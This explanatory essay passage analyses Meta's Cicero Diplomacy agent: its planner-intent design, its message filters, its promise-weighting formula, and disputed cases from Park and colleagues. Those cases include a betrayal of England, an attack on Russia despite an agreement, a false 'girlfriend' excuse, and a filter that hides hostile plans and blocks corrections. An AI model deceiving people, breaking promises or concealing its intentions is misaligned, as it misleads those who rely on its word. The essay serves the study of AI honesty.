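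Cicero has a planner and a separate language model. The planner predicts what each player will do, given the board and the conversations so far, and chooses a move for Cicero. It then passes the language model an "intent", which consists of Cicero's planned moves and the moves it is trying to get the message's recipient to make. The language model writes a message based on the intent, the board and earlier messages.

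The language model needed special training to follow the intent. In records of human games, players' messages often don't match their moves because players lie or change their minds. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict moves from conversations in which players appeared to be truthful, then used it to label every message in the training data with the moves it implied. When experts judged unfiltered messages in 126 situations, 93% were consistent with Cicero's plan, compared with 83% for a version that was given the board but no intent.

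Several filters then remove messages, including one for nonsense and one for messages that make the intended moves seem less likely. In a test, the second filter caught 65% of the messages that contradicted the intent. If 7% of generated messages contradict the plan and the filter misses 35% of those, about 2.5% of all generated messages are contradictions that get through. The filter removes 24% of messages overall, so these contradictions would make up about 3% of the messages that remain, or well over a hundred in the 40 games. This estimate is rough because it combines two small tests and ignores the other filters.

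Another filter removes messages that would make Cicero's planned move less valuable. If Cicero is about to attack England, a message that reveals the attack would help England defend itself, so the filter tends to remove it. The filter thus makes Cicero conceal hostile plans, though it doesn't make Cicero state anything false.

Cicero also recalculates its plan every time it sends or receives a message, and plays whichever plan is the latest. It chooses the move a with the highest value of

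u(a) + λ ln τ(a),

where u is the expected value of the move, τ is the probability that a human would make it after the same conversation, and λ is 0.003. The second term favours moves that fit what Cicero has told people. Suppose the model of human play gives the promised move a probability of 60% and a betrayal 1%. The promise is then worth 0.003 × ln 60 ≈ 0.012. If value runs from 0 to 1, Cicero breaks its promise whenever it expects to gain more than about one percentage point by doing so.

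### Did Cicero deceive people?

Bakhtin and colleagues describe Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners" but acknowledge that it sometimes sent messages that contradicted its plans. Park and colleagues dispute that description and a claim they attribute to Meta's Mike Lewis that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab". They accuse Cicero of premeditated deception, betrayal and a bald-faced lie.

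Park and colleagues' example of premeditation comes from a game in which Cicero played France. Cicero agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, promised England protection if anyone invaded there, and then told Germany that they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain this, because Cicero planned the betrayal before making the promise.

This sequence fits their definition of deception well, since the promise gave England a false belief that helped Cicero win. It is less clear whether Cicero planned the deception. According to Bakhtin and colleagues, it reasoned about dialogue only in terms of moves for the current turn and didn't model how its messages would affect relationships over the game. An intent consists of moves, so it can't fully represent a promise to help "if anyone invades". The language model could have written the promise because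 human players write such things, and the filters could have let it through because it didn't conflict with the current moves. Checking this would require comparing each message with Cicero's intent at the time, but Park and colleagues base their case on the transcripts.

Betrayal is easier to establish. Playing as Austria, Cicero attacked Russia after agreeing not to. We would expect this from a planner that gives so little weight to its promises, and every message could still have matched the plan when Cicero sent it. Meta designed Cicero mainly to be honest about its current plan, which is different from keeping its word.

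When the Russian player asked why Cicero had attacked, Cicero replied that it had expected Russia to take the guaranteed gains in Turkey and then betray it. Because this reply gave a reason rather than reporting a plan, the system had much less control over it. Bakhtin and colleagues write that their intents limited Cicero's ability to control explanations of its actions. The planner predicts other players' moves, so it may have predicted an attack by Russia. But an intent contains only moves, not the comparison that led to them. If the reply was accurate, the language model had inferred the reason from the game or guessed it.

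The supposed bald-faced lie came after Cicero's servers had been down for ten minutes. A player asked where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. (Philosophers usually reserve "bald-faced" for lies that everyone involved recognises as false, and this player presumably didn't.) The reply didn't contradict any plan, because nothing in the planner concerned phones or girlfriends. It fits Frankfurt's description of bullshit better than the traditional definition of a lie. The wider impression that Cicero was human, however, came from Meta's decision to enter it anonymously. The website warned users that it took part in AI research, but the players learned which opponent was an AI only after the study. People are responsible for that impression, as in the delivery company example.

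### Counting broken promises

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, counted broken commitments instead of selecting examples. They ran 24 games between people and Cicero, in which the players knew that an AI was taking part. A program extracted the moves promised in each message and compared them with the moves the sender made. It found broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people, 1.2% of people's messages to Cicero and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. But the players marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies and only 7.1% of other people's.

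These figures suggest that Cicero broke specific promises less often than people did, but they don't refute Park and colleagues. Only about half of the broken commitments the program flagged were real, and it missed about 30% of the real ones. It also can't detect a false offer of alliance, which is closer to what Park and colleagues describe. The human players marked 318 of their own messages as lies, while the program flagged only 98 of their messages, so most lies in Diplomacy probably aren't broken promises about a particular move.

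There is no comparable count of Cicero's lies, because Cicero couldn't mark which of its own messages were lies. The nearest equivalent would be the number of messages that contradicted its intent at the time. Wongkamjan and colleagues logged the intents but used them to measure persuasion. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) uses a reward model from Cicero to flag proposals where deception is likely, without needing access to the sender's intentions.

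Wongkamjan and colleagues count an unannounced change of plan as deception even if the sender meant the promise, because the listener may still be relying on it. Chisholm and Feehan similarly hold that one can deceive people by letting them keep a false belief. If a planner constantly replans, as a Diplomacy agent or a car does, its explainer therefore has to correct earlier plan reports as well as make accurate new ones. The main Cicero paper describes no step for correcting earlier reports, and the filter that protects the value of Cicero's moves would tend to block corrections. For example, if Cicero promised England peace and then decided to attack, a message correcting the promise would be the kind that the filter removes.
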